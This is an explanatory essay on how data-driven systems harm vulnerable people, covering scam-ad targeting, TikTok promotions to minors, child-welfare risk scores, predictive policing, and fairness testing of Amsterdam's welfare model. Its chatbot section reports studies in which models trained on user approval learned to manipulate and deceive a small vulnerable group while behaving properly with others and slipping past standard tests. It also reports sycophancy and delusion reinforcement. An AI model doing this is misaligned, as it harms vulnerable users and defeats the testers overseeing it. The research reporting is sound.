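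Meta, Facebook's owner, changed its ad delivery system after a settlement with the US Department of Justice in 2022. For housing ads, and voluntarily for job and credit ads, it now compares the people who have seen an ad with those who could have seen it, and adjusts the bids if the mix of sexes or races differs too much. Imana and colleagues tested the change by running the same real-world ads with and without it. The change reduced the skew but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement also counts views instead of viewers, so Meta could improve its figures by showing one woman the same ad for a flat four times. When the team split the advertiser's budget instead, every group saw more of the ads than under Meta's method, at lower cost. Neither method takes account of debt, so neither would help the woman in arrears.

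The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) checked TikTok using three pairs of fake accounts, each made up of a supposed minor and a supposed adult with the same interests. Over ten days the accounts received 7,095 videos, of which software classified 1,346 as commercial. TikTok showed the minors few formal advertisements (those an advertiser pays the platform to promote) and did not match them to the minors' interests.

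But influencers and brands also post promotional videos without paying TikTok, and the law's definition of an advertisement leaves these out. The recommendation system matched these videos to the minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as it matched formal ads to the adults' interests, and most strongly when the creator had not disclosed the promotion. The audit used six fake accounts, so it cannot show how common this is across TikTok, and matching videos to minors' interests does not by itself show harm. It does show that TikTok complied with the rule for formal ads while the same sort of targeting continued through promotional videos.

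### What Meta's documents add

Outside researchers can see only what these systems produce, but *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, a Reuters investigation from November 2025 reprinted in Gulf Times, draws on documents written inside Meta between 2021 and 2025. According to these documents, a user who clicks on a scam advertisement is likely to see more of them, because the personalisation system treats the click as a sign of interest. The system therefore tends to direct more scams at people who have just fallen for one, or nearly did.

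One of the documents, from December 2024, estimates that Meta's platforms show users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, and another puts the revenue from them at about $7 billion a year. Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and other banned goods and services.

Meta's systems banned an advertiser only when they put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or more. Below that level, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more in the ad auction. The higher prices should reduce the number of scam ads, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that reports of scams fell in tests while advertising revenue dipped slightly. But a price penalty drives out the least profitable frauds first, so those that remain may be the ones that take the most from each victim. According to one document, in the first half of 2025 the team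 that vetted advertisers could not take measures that cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, though Stone said this was not a hard limit.

Stone called the documents selective and the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate ads, but he did not give a better figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents, as reported, do not show how many more scam ads a person sees after clicking on one, which is the most important number here. They also do not establish how much of the money people lost was due to personalisation. Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States, but "involved" covers everything from a targeted advertisement to a message from a hijacked account.

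Figures from outside the company have the same weakness. America's consumer protection agency reports that nearly 30% of people who said they lost money to a scam in 2025 traced it to social media (FTC, 2026), but this share can include scams that need no advertisement, such as dating fraud. Fraudsters also do some of the targeting themselves. *Grandma got her gun* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) found that advertisements for fake gun permits reached millions of people on Meta's platforms and often targeted older people and veterans.

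A class action described in Tech Justice Law's *Consumer Federation of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* and a Californian county's suit reported by Fortune (2026) allege that Meta profits from scam advertising. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess the risk of scam ads properly or take effective measures against them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still respond. The Commission's examples concern fake accounts, poor reporting tools and scammers' tactics, so proving them might not settle whether the delivery system directs scam ads to the people most likely to fall for them.

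### Chatbots that learn to please

After the initial training, companies adjust their chatbots by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Many ratings come from paid workers, but a company can also use its customers' thumbs-up ratings. Most customers give a thumbs-up to answers that help them, and some also give one to answers that agree with them. If a few customers would give a thumbs-up to bad advice, and their messages distinguish them from the rest, the training rewards the model for giving them bad advice.

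In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to manipulate or deceive users when trained on user approval. They trained small open models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, on approval from simulated users, whose messages another language model wrote. The conversations were about personal problems, bookings, politics, and whether to do something harmful. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive when this earned approval. In one example, a trained model told a recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week.

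The team then made only 2% of the simulated users easy to manipulate. The model still learned to pick them out, and it behaved properly with the rest. This is because encouraging everybody's worst ideas would lose the approval of the other 98%, while encouraging only those of the 2% gains their approval without losing anyone else's. Such a fault is hard to find because a tester who talks to the model as an ordinary user will get ordinary answers. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language also mostly missed the change. Adding safety examples to the training, or having a second model filter out bad answers, helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

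This is unusually clean evidence for the view that data practices and platforms produce vulnerability, because the researchers controlled the whole setup and could compare the same model before and after training. But they also wrote the instructions that made the simulated users approve of bad advice. Nobody knows what share of real users would approve of it, or how clearly those users would reveal that tendency. Commercial developers also combine user ratings with other rewards, which may limit the effect.

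Those other rewards do not always work. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. People noticed within days because the model flattered users in general, but they might have taken longer if it had flattered only one user in fifty.

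A chatbot can also harm someone without giving any single answer that a reviewer would mark as wrong. *Situating Vulnerability* argues that the harm often builds up over a relationship, as small affirmations make a delusion more coherent or constant availability makes friends seem like hard work. This could happen with a cold chatbot as well as a warm one. The argument is conceptual, but it implies that testers have to look at whole conversations, which several teams have done since 2025.

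In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 twelve-turn conversations in which a user gradually develops a delusion, such as that he has a special mission, and ran each one with eight commercial models. The models averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (reinforcing it). They suggested help or otherwise intervened on only 37% of the occasions that called for it, and never did so in 51 of the 128 conversations. They did worse when the user only hinted at a dangerous plan.

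Developers have since replaced those models, so the figures only describe chatbots as they were in 2025. Repeating the test on newer models could show whether they agree with delusions, but not whether that agreement makes people more deluded, because the scripted user continues in the same way whatever the chatbot replies.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. That sounds like the trajectory *Situating Vulnerability* describes, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The randomly assigned conditions had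 smaller and more mixed effects. For instance, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but somewhat less dependent on the chatbot than conversations on topics they chose freely.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Declarations of love and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, or such claims may keep people talking, and the logs are consistent with both explanations.

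Moore and colleagues chose these people because things had gone badly, so we can't tell from their records how often this happens or how the same 19 people would have fared without a chatbot. Some of them may already have been getting ill. However, *Situating Vulnerability* cites research in which companion chatbots supported isolated users and, in some cases, eased students' suicidal thoughts when they had nobody else to talk to. A ban on warm replies would remove that support.

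The experiments have shown that training on approval can produce a model that exploits a few people, and the logs contain conversations where something similar seems to happen. No study has yet traced the whole path in real users, from a change in training to a change in someone's health. The companies could come closest, because they know which customers received which version of a model and can see what those customers wrote afterwards.

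### Scores built from public records

A family with good private insurance can have a father's addiction treated at a private clinic, and the government may never hear of it. A family without such insurance goes to a public clinic, which keeps a record. If a public agency later builds a model from its own records, the model will use much more data about the second family.

In a hypothetical county, 1,000 families rely on public health care and 1,000 pay privately. In each group, 100 families have a parent with an addiction. The county's records identify 60 of these parents in the public group but only 5 in the private group, who came to its attention through the jail. A model trained on the records correctly learns that children are at greater risk when a parent's addiction is recorded. It then gives higher risk scores to 60 families in the public group and 5 in the private group, though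 addiction is equally common in both. This also hurts children in the other 95 private-group families affected by addiction, because their scores don't reflect it.

The best-known case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016 for calls to its child-abuse hotline. When someone reports a family, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The tool searches the county's records on the family, including past welfare cases, time in jail, and use of public mental health services, and produces a score from 1 to 20. The score is based on the likelihood that a court will place the child in foster care within two years. The screener normally makes the decision, but the highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides them.

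The political scientist Virginia Eubanks called this "poverty profiling" in *Automating Inequality* (2018). She found that a quarter of the variables recorded the use of programmes for people on low incomes, such as food assistance. Counting variables is a crude test because it doesn't show how much each one raises or lowers the score. But she was right about where the data came from. The county has no record of a middle-class family hiring a nanny or a private therapist.

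Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, looked more closely at the tool's design. Some of the variables record whether a person has *ever* been in jail or used certain public services, so a mother who was in jail at nineteen still has that entry at thirty-five and cannot remove it. In the language of layers, the county had turned a temporary layer of vulnerability into a permanent one. The tool also gives the household the score of its highest-scoring child, which tends to raise the scores of large families. The designers could have made both choices differently.

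A 2019 evaluation for the county by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince was more favourable to the tool. It found that screeners became somewhat better at identifying children who needed help, without investigating a larger share of families. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those that would have followed from the score alone. Using only the score, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, but the screeners' judgement reduced the gap to 9 points. The same score could therefore do more or less harm, depending on how free staff were to disagree with it.

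A randomised trial in Colorado is stronger evidence for such scores than anything from Pittsburgh. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report that child protection workers there saw a similar score for a randomly chosen set of cases. Children in those cases were less likely to go to hospital later with injuries than children whose scores were not shown. A tool can therefore protect children, at least on average, even when it draws on uneven records. But the unevenness still affects who is harmed by false alarms.

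None of this research measures how much of a poor family's score comes from danger to the child and how much from having more records on file. Separating the two would require equally complete records on richer families, which private clinics have no duty to supply. Poverty can endanger children, so some of the difference in scores may be justified. Another problem is that the tool predicts foster care placement, which is partly the county's own decision. If judges and caseworkers have been quicker to remove the children of poor parents, the model will predict those removals accurately, and the predictions will count as successes in a test of its accuracy.

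### Decisions that shape their own evidence

Police departments can face this problem every day, because they find many crimes by looking for them. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac fed drug arrests from Oakland, California, into the published version of PredPol's commercial algorithm for forecasting where crime would occur. Police following its forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

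Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) explained how such a difference can grow in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They modelled the system as an urn containing balls of two colours, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day the police department draws a ball, sends its patrol to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The balls represent recorded crimes, so a neighbourhood with more records gets more patrols, and more patrols produce more records.

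Suppose both neighbourhoods start with ten recorded crimes. A patrol finds a crime on six visits out of ten in neighbourhood A and four out of ten in B. A fair system would send the patrol to A on 60% of days. The figures below show the average path, without random variation.

| Day | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
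| 71 | 34 | 23 | 60% |
| 192 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 633 | 270 | 90 | 75% |
| 1,425 | 640 | 160 | 80% |

After ten weeks the system reaches the right answer, but then it overshoots. Neighbourhood A gets more patrols, and each patrol there also finds more crime, so the system counts the real difference twice. If the department carried on long enough, nearly every patrol would go to A, even though four in ten visits to B would still find a crime. The records would never look wrong to the police, because every entry is a real crime.

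The loop can do damage even when there is no real difference between the two places. If patrols find crime equally often in both, but A starts with twelve records and B with eight, A will on average keep getting 60% of the patrols, because nothing corrects the initial imbalance. Whatever caused the extra records, perhaps one zealous sergeant, can influence the patrols for years.

Ensign and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to give a discovered crime less weight the more likely the department was to send a patrol there. In the urn, a crime found in A adds a ball only with a probability equal to B's current share of the balls, and a crime found in B adds one with a probability equal to A's share. With this correction, the system in the table settles at 60%. Reports from residents also weaken the loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, but in the model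 the reports do not remove it entirely.

Those reports are also flawed. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated a system for Bogotá that used only victims' reports. Because victims in some districts are less likely to go to the police, the system overlooked crime there and sent too many patrols elsewhere. With this data source, the people who lost out were those in the under-reported districts, who became more exposed to crime, whereas people in Oakland would have become more exposed to the police.

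It is less certain how much of this happens on real streets. The urn model sends one patrol to one place and assumes that policing does not change the amount of crime. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which an algorithm chose the patrol areas on some days and human analysts chose them on others. They found no significant difference between the two methods in the ethnic mix of people arrested. Two of the three had helped to found PredPol, but the randomised design is still a strength of the study. However, the analysts worked from similar police records, so the trial could not show whether both methods were repeating an older pattern. It also did not test the feedback loop itself, which would take years of one system learning from its own results.

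Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed in 2023. That year, the news site The Markup checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than one in two hundred matched a crime that was later reported. Predictions this inaccurate might not create much of a feedback loop, although they could still send officers to the same streets repeatedly. Crime forecasting has continued elsewhere. *Automated Racism* (2025), a report by Amnesty International UK, found that almost three quarters of British police forces had used some form of it. The report documents where the systems are used and what people in the affected neighbourhoods say about them, but it does not measure whether the forecasts have drifted away from where crime happens. To measure that, a police force would have to send some patrols to randomly chosen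 places and compare what they found with what patrols found in the forecast areas.

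## What do fairness tests assume about groups, and what do they miss?

Few organisations follow a system for long enough to see a feedback loop. Most fairness tests instead compare groups within a batch of past decisions, and a *group fairness criterion* specifies which figure must be equal across the groups. Amsterdam tested a model for checking welfare applications this way, with unusual care, and let journalists examine the results.

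### Three criteria

Suppose a city uses a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. A is the applicant's group, S is the model's risk score, D is the decision (1 if the model flags the application, 0 if it doesn't) and Y is the truth (1 if there really is something to investigate). P(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the model flags an application from someone in group a.

*Demographic parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

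P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

The formula does not include the actual outcome, Y, so a model could pass the test by flagging the right people in one group and random people in the other.

*Equalised odds* requires equal error rates. The model has to flag the same share of each group's correct applications, and the same share of each group's faulty ones:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

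When y = 0, this share is the false-alarm rate.

*Calibration* requires a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. If 70% of the men who score 0.7 have a faulty application, so should 70% of the women who score 0.7:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s

A model can satisfy one fairness criterion and fail another. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The company that sold it replied that the score was equally accurate for both groups. The two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending, so it was mathematically impossible to equalise both accuracy and false alarms (Weinberg, 2022, *Rethinking Fairness*).

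All three formulas condition on A. The tester reads A from a file without asking how it got there or what it has meant in the person's life. The tester also treats Y as fixed, even if it is only an investigator's opinion. To pass the test, engineers can retrain the model or move the threshold, which changes only S or D. Each decision counts once, so the result is the same whether a thousand decisions concern a thousand people or a hundred people ten times each.

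### Twelve checks a year

Suppose a model raises a false alarm for 5% of the honest people it screens in every group. One group goes through the screening once a year. The other receives a benefit, so the welfare office screens its members every month. An honest person in the first group has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year. If the screenings are independent, an honest person in the second group has a 0.95¹², or about 54%, chance of getting through all twelve without a false alarm, and therefore about a 46% chance of at least one.

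A test of error rates would show no difference between the two groups. With 1,000 honest people in each, 1,000 screenings of the first group produce 50 false alarms and 12,000 screenings of the second produce 600, a rate of 5% in both.

Real screenings are unlikely to be independent, because a person's file changes little from month to month. In the extreme case, the model wrongly flags the same 50 people in the second group every month. The yearly chance of at least one false alarm is then back to 5%, but those 50 people get twelve each. The second group still gets 600 false alarms to the first group's 50, so independence affects only how many people receive them.

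A tester could discover this by counting false alarms per person, but only if they thought to compare people on benefits with everyone else, and receiving benefits is not usually a protected attribute. Engineers could not easily correct it either. To lower the second group's yearly chance of a false alarm to 5% without changing the timetable, they would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.4% per screening, and the model would then fail the test of equal error rates.

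Repeated checks can be a heavy burden. One person in Denmark who had faced checks on their benefits told Amnesty International, "We are always afraid," according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful with welfare algorithms. The national government had used one to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw jointly investigated Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer welfare algorithm, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints their main article.

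When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first reading. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. The city projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), preventing debt was the main aim, because people who receive too much benefit have to repay the excess.

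The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that lets staff see how much each characteristic adds to a score. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so Y partly recorded earlier investigators' judgments.

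The city chose to test fairness by the share of all people in a group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated other measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants (demographic parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
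| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate (half of equalised odds) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (related to calibration) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants. By the last it was harder on Dutch applicants, since a flag against one of them was more often a mistake. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications in this data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones really were worth investigating, at least in the investigators' judgement. If p is that share, and m is the share of flags that are mistaken, then counting the wrongly flagged people in two ways gives

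false-alarm rate = detection rate × p / (1 − p) × m / (1 − m)

Suppose the model had been equally good at detecting faulty applications in both groups, and its flags had been equally reliable. The false-alarm rate would still have been about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, because a larger share of non-Dutch applications were faulty.

When p differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot make all these measures equal, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem a little when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

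The city's own measure, the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, also has a weakness. If that share had been 15% in both groups, applicants with nothing to investigate would still have had a 28% chance of being wrongly flagged if they were Dutch and a 37% chance if they were not, because such applicants made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

### Bias before and after the correction

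In May 2022 the city ran the first version on recent applications, and investigators checked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. They showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

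The data scientists then reweighted the training data. They gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among the cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the remaining cases. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in that data. After retraining, the city's measure was almost equal for the two groups, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

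The correction widened other gaps. The difference in how often a flag was mistaken became much larger. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that difference also increased. The city did not notice because, unlike Lighthouse Reports, it had never compared parents with other applicants.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

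Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because cases worth investigating were so common in the training data. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but a low one does not explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may partly explain the change. In a hypothetical example where a model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The city also failed to exactly reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran them for the journalists.

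### The objections and the outcome

The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officials approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-person committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city presented its plan to the council in autumn 2021, then cut the number of variables and dropped age in response to the council's comments. After six months the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", and that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check*, a 2024 notice of an article on the project, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm.

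The council's argument about proportion was sober, though Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. Comparing groups cannot answer that argument, because a model that needlessly investigates people at the same rate in every group passes the test, however many people it investigates. The council was not unusual in its distrust. In a study described in Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions. People who were not on benefits overestimated recipients' trust, even when the researchers paid them to guess realistically.

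Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that the correction might make the model fair to migrants in general but leave it unfair to migrant women. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| Wrongly flagged, out of 100 people of each kind | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 5 | 15 | 20 of 200 |
| Non-Dutch | 15 | 5 | 20 of 200 |
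| Both nationalities | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 40 of 400 |

The model passes a test by nationality and a test by sex, yet it wrongly flags non-Dutch women three times as often as Dutch women. A tester can look for this by comparing combinations of attributes, but the groups soon become too small. Two sexes, three classes of nationality, four age bands and three kinds of parental status make 72 combinations. The pilot's 1,600 applications would give each combination an average of 22, with perhaps two or three wrongly flagged.

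In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, who had shown bias against women and Dutch nationals in the city's own test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times. Its entry in the national Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and still contains the claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

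The group tests were useful because they exposed a serious bias before the model affected anyone, measured an uncorrected bias among the caseworkers, and gave the city a reason to stop. Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. The 2022 trial partly avoided that problem because investigators checked the flags without acting on them, but its results did not predict what the corrected model would do a year later.

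### What lies outside the comparison

Programmers often treat a system as a box defined by its inputs and outputs, and ignore everything around it. This abstraction lets them reuse the same code for many purposes. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that abstraction goes wrong when the goal is fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or a welfare system, not of the software inside it. They describe five ways this happens, which they call "traps".

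The *framing trap* is to test the model without the people who act on its output. Suppose a vendor guarantees that a risk score for defendants keeps the racial gap in detention below a certain size. The guarantee depends on judges following the score. If they follow it only sometimes, or overrule it more readily for white defendants, the guarantee may be worthless. People can also improve on a score, as the hotline screeners in Allegheny County did when they roughly halved the racial gap in investigations.

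The *portability trap* is the mistake of moving a solution from one setting to another as if the setting did not matter. Selbst and colleagues point out that even two courts may have different concerns about fairness. Smart Check moved only from past investigations to new applications in the same city, and the correction still did not carry over.

The *formalism trap* is to expect a formula to capture everything people mean by fairness. An employer breaks the law by firing someone because of her race but not by firing her for stealing, although the outcome is the same. A formula also cannot determine which errors matter most. An employer who interviews a weak candidate by mistake loses an hour, but a defendant whom a court wrongly rates as dangerous may be kept in jail.

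The *ripple effect trap* is to overlook how a tool changes the institution that adopts it. Weinberg cites Green and Hu's worry that a score for reoffending could lead judges to think of sentencing mainly as a way to keep dangerous people locked up. The *solutionism trap* is to assume that the answer must be technology. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council and other advocates thought the real problems were that benefits had not kept up with prices and that recipients had to document every change in their circumstances. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

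Naudts (2024) argues in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* that a fairness measure covers one moment and only the people who get as far as the decision. For example, a bank can treat all its loan applicants equally even if many people never apply because they expect a refusal, and no comparison of applicants could include them.

These criticisms don't make the comparisons wrong. A tester can make a comparison cover more of the sociotechnical arrangement by including judges in the test or counting false alarms per person. But someone has to decide to do this, and the three formulas don't show what is missing.

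### Race and sex as social relations

The group labels may be unreliable. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica took each defendant's race from the records of a sheriff's office in Florida. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) reports that Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, later said he did not know how the county had classified people. The records treated "Hispanic" as a race, while the US census treats it as an ethnicity. Even within one jurisdiction, the same person can be listed under different races in different records.

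Hanna and colleagues think that better record-keeping would not be enough. They see race as a relation between people that states and other institutions created and that still affects who gets what. Researchers could therefore measure several aspects of it, such as how a person identifies, which box she ticks on a form and what race strangers take her to be. A police officer who stops a driver reacts to what he sees, so a study of police stops needs to record how drivers appear to others. A study of voting may do better to ask people how they identify.

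A person's racial category can also change with their social status. Hanna and colleagues cite survey research in which people who had lost a job or gone to prison were more likely to move to a darker racial category, while people who had risen in status tended to move to a lighter one. The group label therefore partly depends on the kind of outcome the tester wants to compare, but the fairness formulas treat that label, A, as fixed beforehand.

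Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, criticise a different kind of test, which uses a causal model to check whether a woman would have received the same decision if she had been a man and everything else had stayed the same. The test assumes that sex is a trait that can be changed without changing the rest of her life. They argue that many of the supposed effects of sex, such as the work people expect a woman to do, are part of what it is to be a woman in a particular society.

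In the standard example, Berkeley's graduate programs in 1973 admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Most of the gap disappeared within departments, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Someone who thinks of sex as a separate trait may conclude that the women chose departments that were harder to get into, but others may reply that steering women towards certain subjects was part of how universities and schools treated them. We cannot tell from the admissions figures which description is fair to the women.

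This objection weakens tests that imagine changing someone's sex or race more than it weakens a plain comparison of error rates. To find that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often, Amsterdam needed only labels that roughly matched how the caseworkers saw people, not a theory of what a woman is. Hanna and colleagues also want to keep racial categories. They reject a proposal to replace them with "race-like" groups that software would infer from patterns such as residential segregation, because race already affects people's lives and should be measured as such.

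### Groups without a name

An algorithm can also disadvantage people who share no protected attribute. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of "algorithmic group". The first kind is easy to understand but has no protection in discrimination law, such as dog owners, gamblers, single parents and poor people. The second kind makes no sense to people, because the software forms it from data such as mouse movements or the pixels in a picture. The woman in rent arrears belongs to a group of the first kind. People with several past addresses and an earlier benefit claim might too, if Smart Check had wrongly flagged them more than others.

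European discrimination law would help such people only if they could show a link to a protected ground, which Wachter doubts they often could. The EU's Court of Justice has refused to add obesity or chronic illness to the protected grounds in employment law. It also refused to recognise a combined ground of age and sexual orientation in the case of a man whose partner could not qualify for a survivor's pension because the man was already too old when civil partnerships became legal. A court that rejects these claims is unlikely to protect video gamers. Members of an algorithmic group may also not know that the group exists, and it may last only until the next update.

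Wachter admits that the usual reasons for forbidding discrimination fit badly with many of the groups that software sorts people into. Dog owners, for example, have not been oppressed for centuries, and people don't consider them morally inferior. She argues that people cannot change a characteristic they don't know about or understand, so the software's category is as fixed for them as one they were born with. She calls this "artificial immutability". A student who needs better grades to enter university can study harder, but an applicant whom a lender rejects because of her mouse movements doesn't know what to do differently. Wachter thinks publishing the criteria would not be enough, because people also need some control over them.

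The argument is convincing for loans, jobs and welfare, where a refusal can change the course of someone's life. It would be too broad if it applied to every group that software forms, since a shop's recommendation system sorts customers into thousands of groups and most do no harm. Poor people are also an odd example of a new kind of group, because officials treated them with suspicion long before computers existed. Algorithms add the ability to identify them from their behaviour, without asking about their income.

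### Why testers still need the labels

Although Smart Check did not use nationality, its first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. The city could detect this only because it had their nationality on file. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) report in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that systems which ignore sensitive attributes have often proved just as discriminatory as the procedures they replaced. Without demographic data, somebody usually exposes a flagrant case, the company patches the system, and subtler discrimination continues. They also report that American health authorities asked for the race of everyone treated for COVID-19 symptoms, but many local and state offices did not record it, which for a time obscured how exposed Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

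Amsterdam's welfare office has the same difficulty with its staff. In a 2024 draft letter to councillors, City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, officials explain that the office does not ask for or record applicants' religion or origin, so that this information cannot bias a decision. The letter also reports 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023. The office does not sort these complaints by type, and since 2020 it had registered only four with the word "discrimination" in the description. Discrimination may be rare there, or people may not use that word when they complain about it.

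Nationality is only a partial substitute for origin. An applicant born in Amsterdam to Surinamese parents would normally count as Dutch, so a test that compares applicants by nationality would miss bias based on her origin. Many of the parents the national government wrongly accused in the childcare scandal were the children of migrants.

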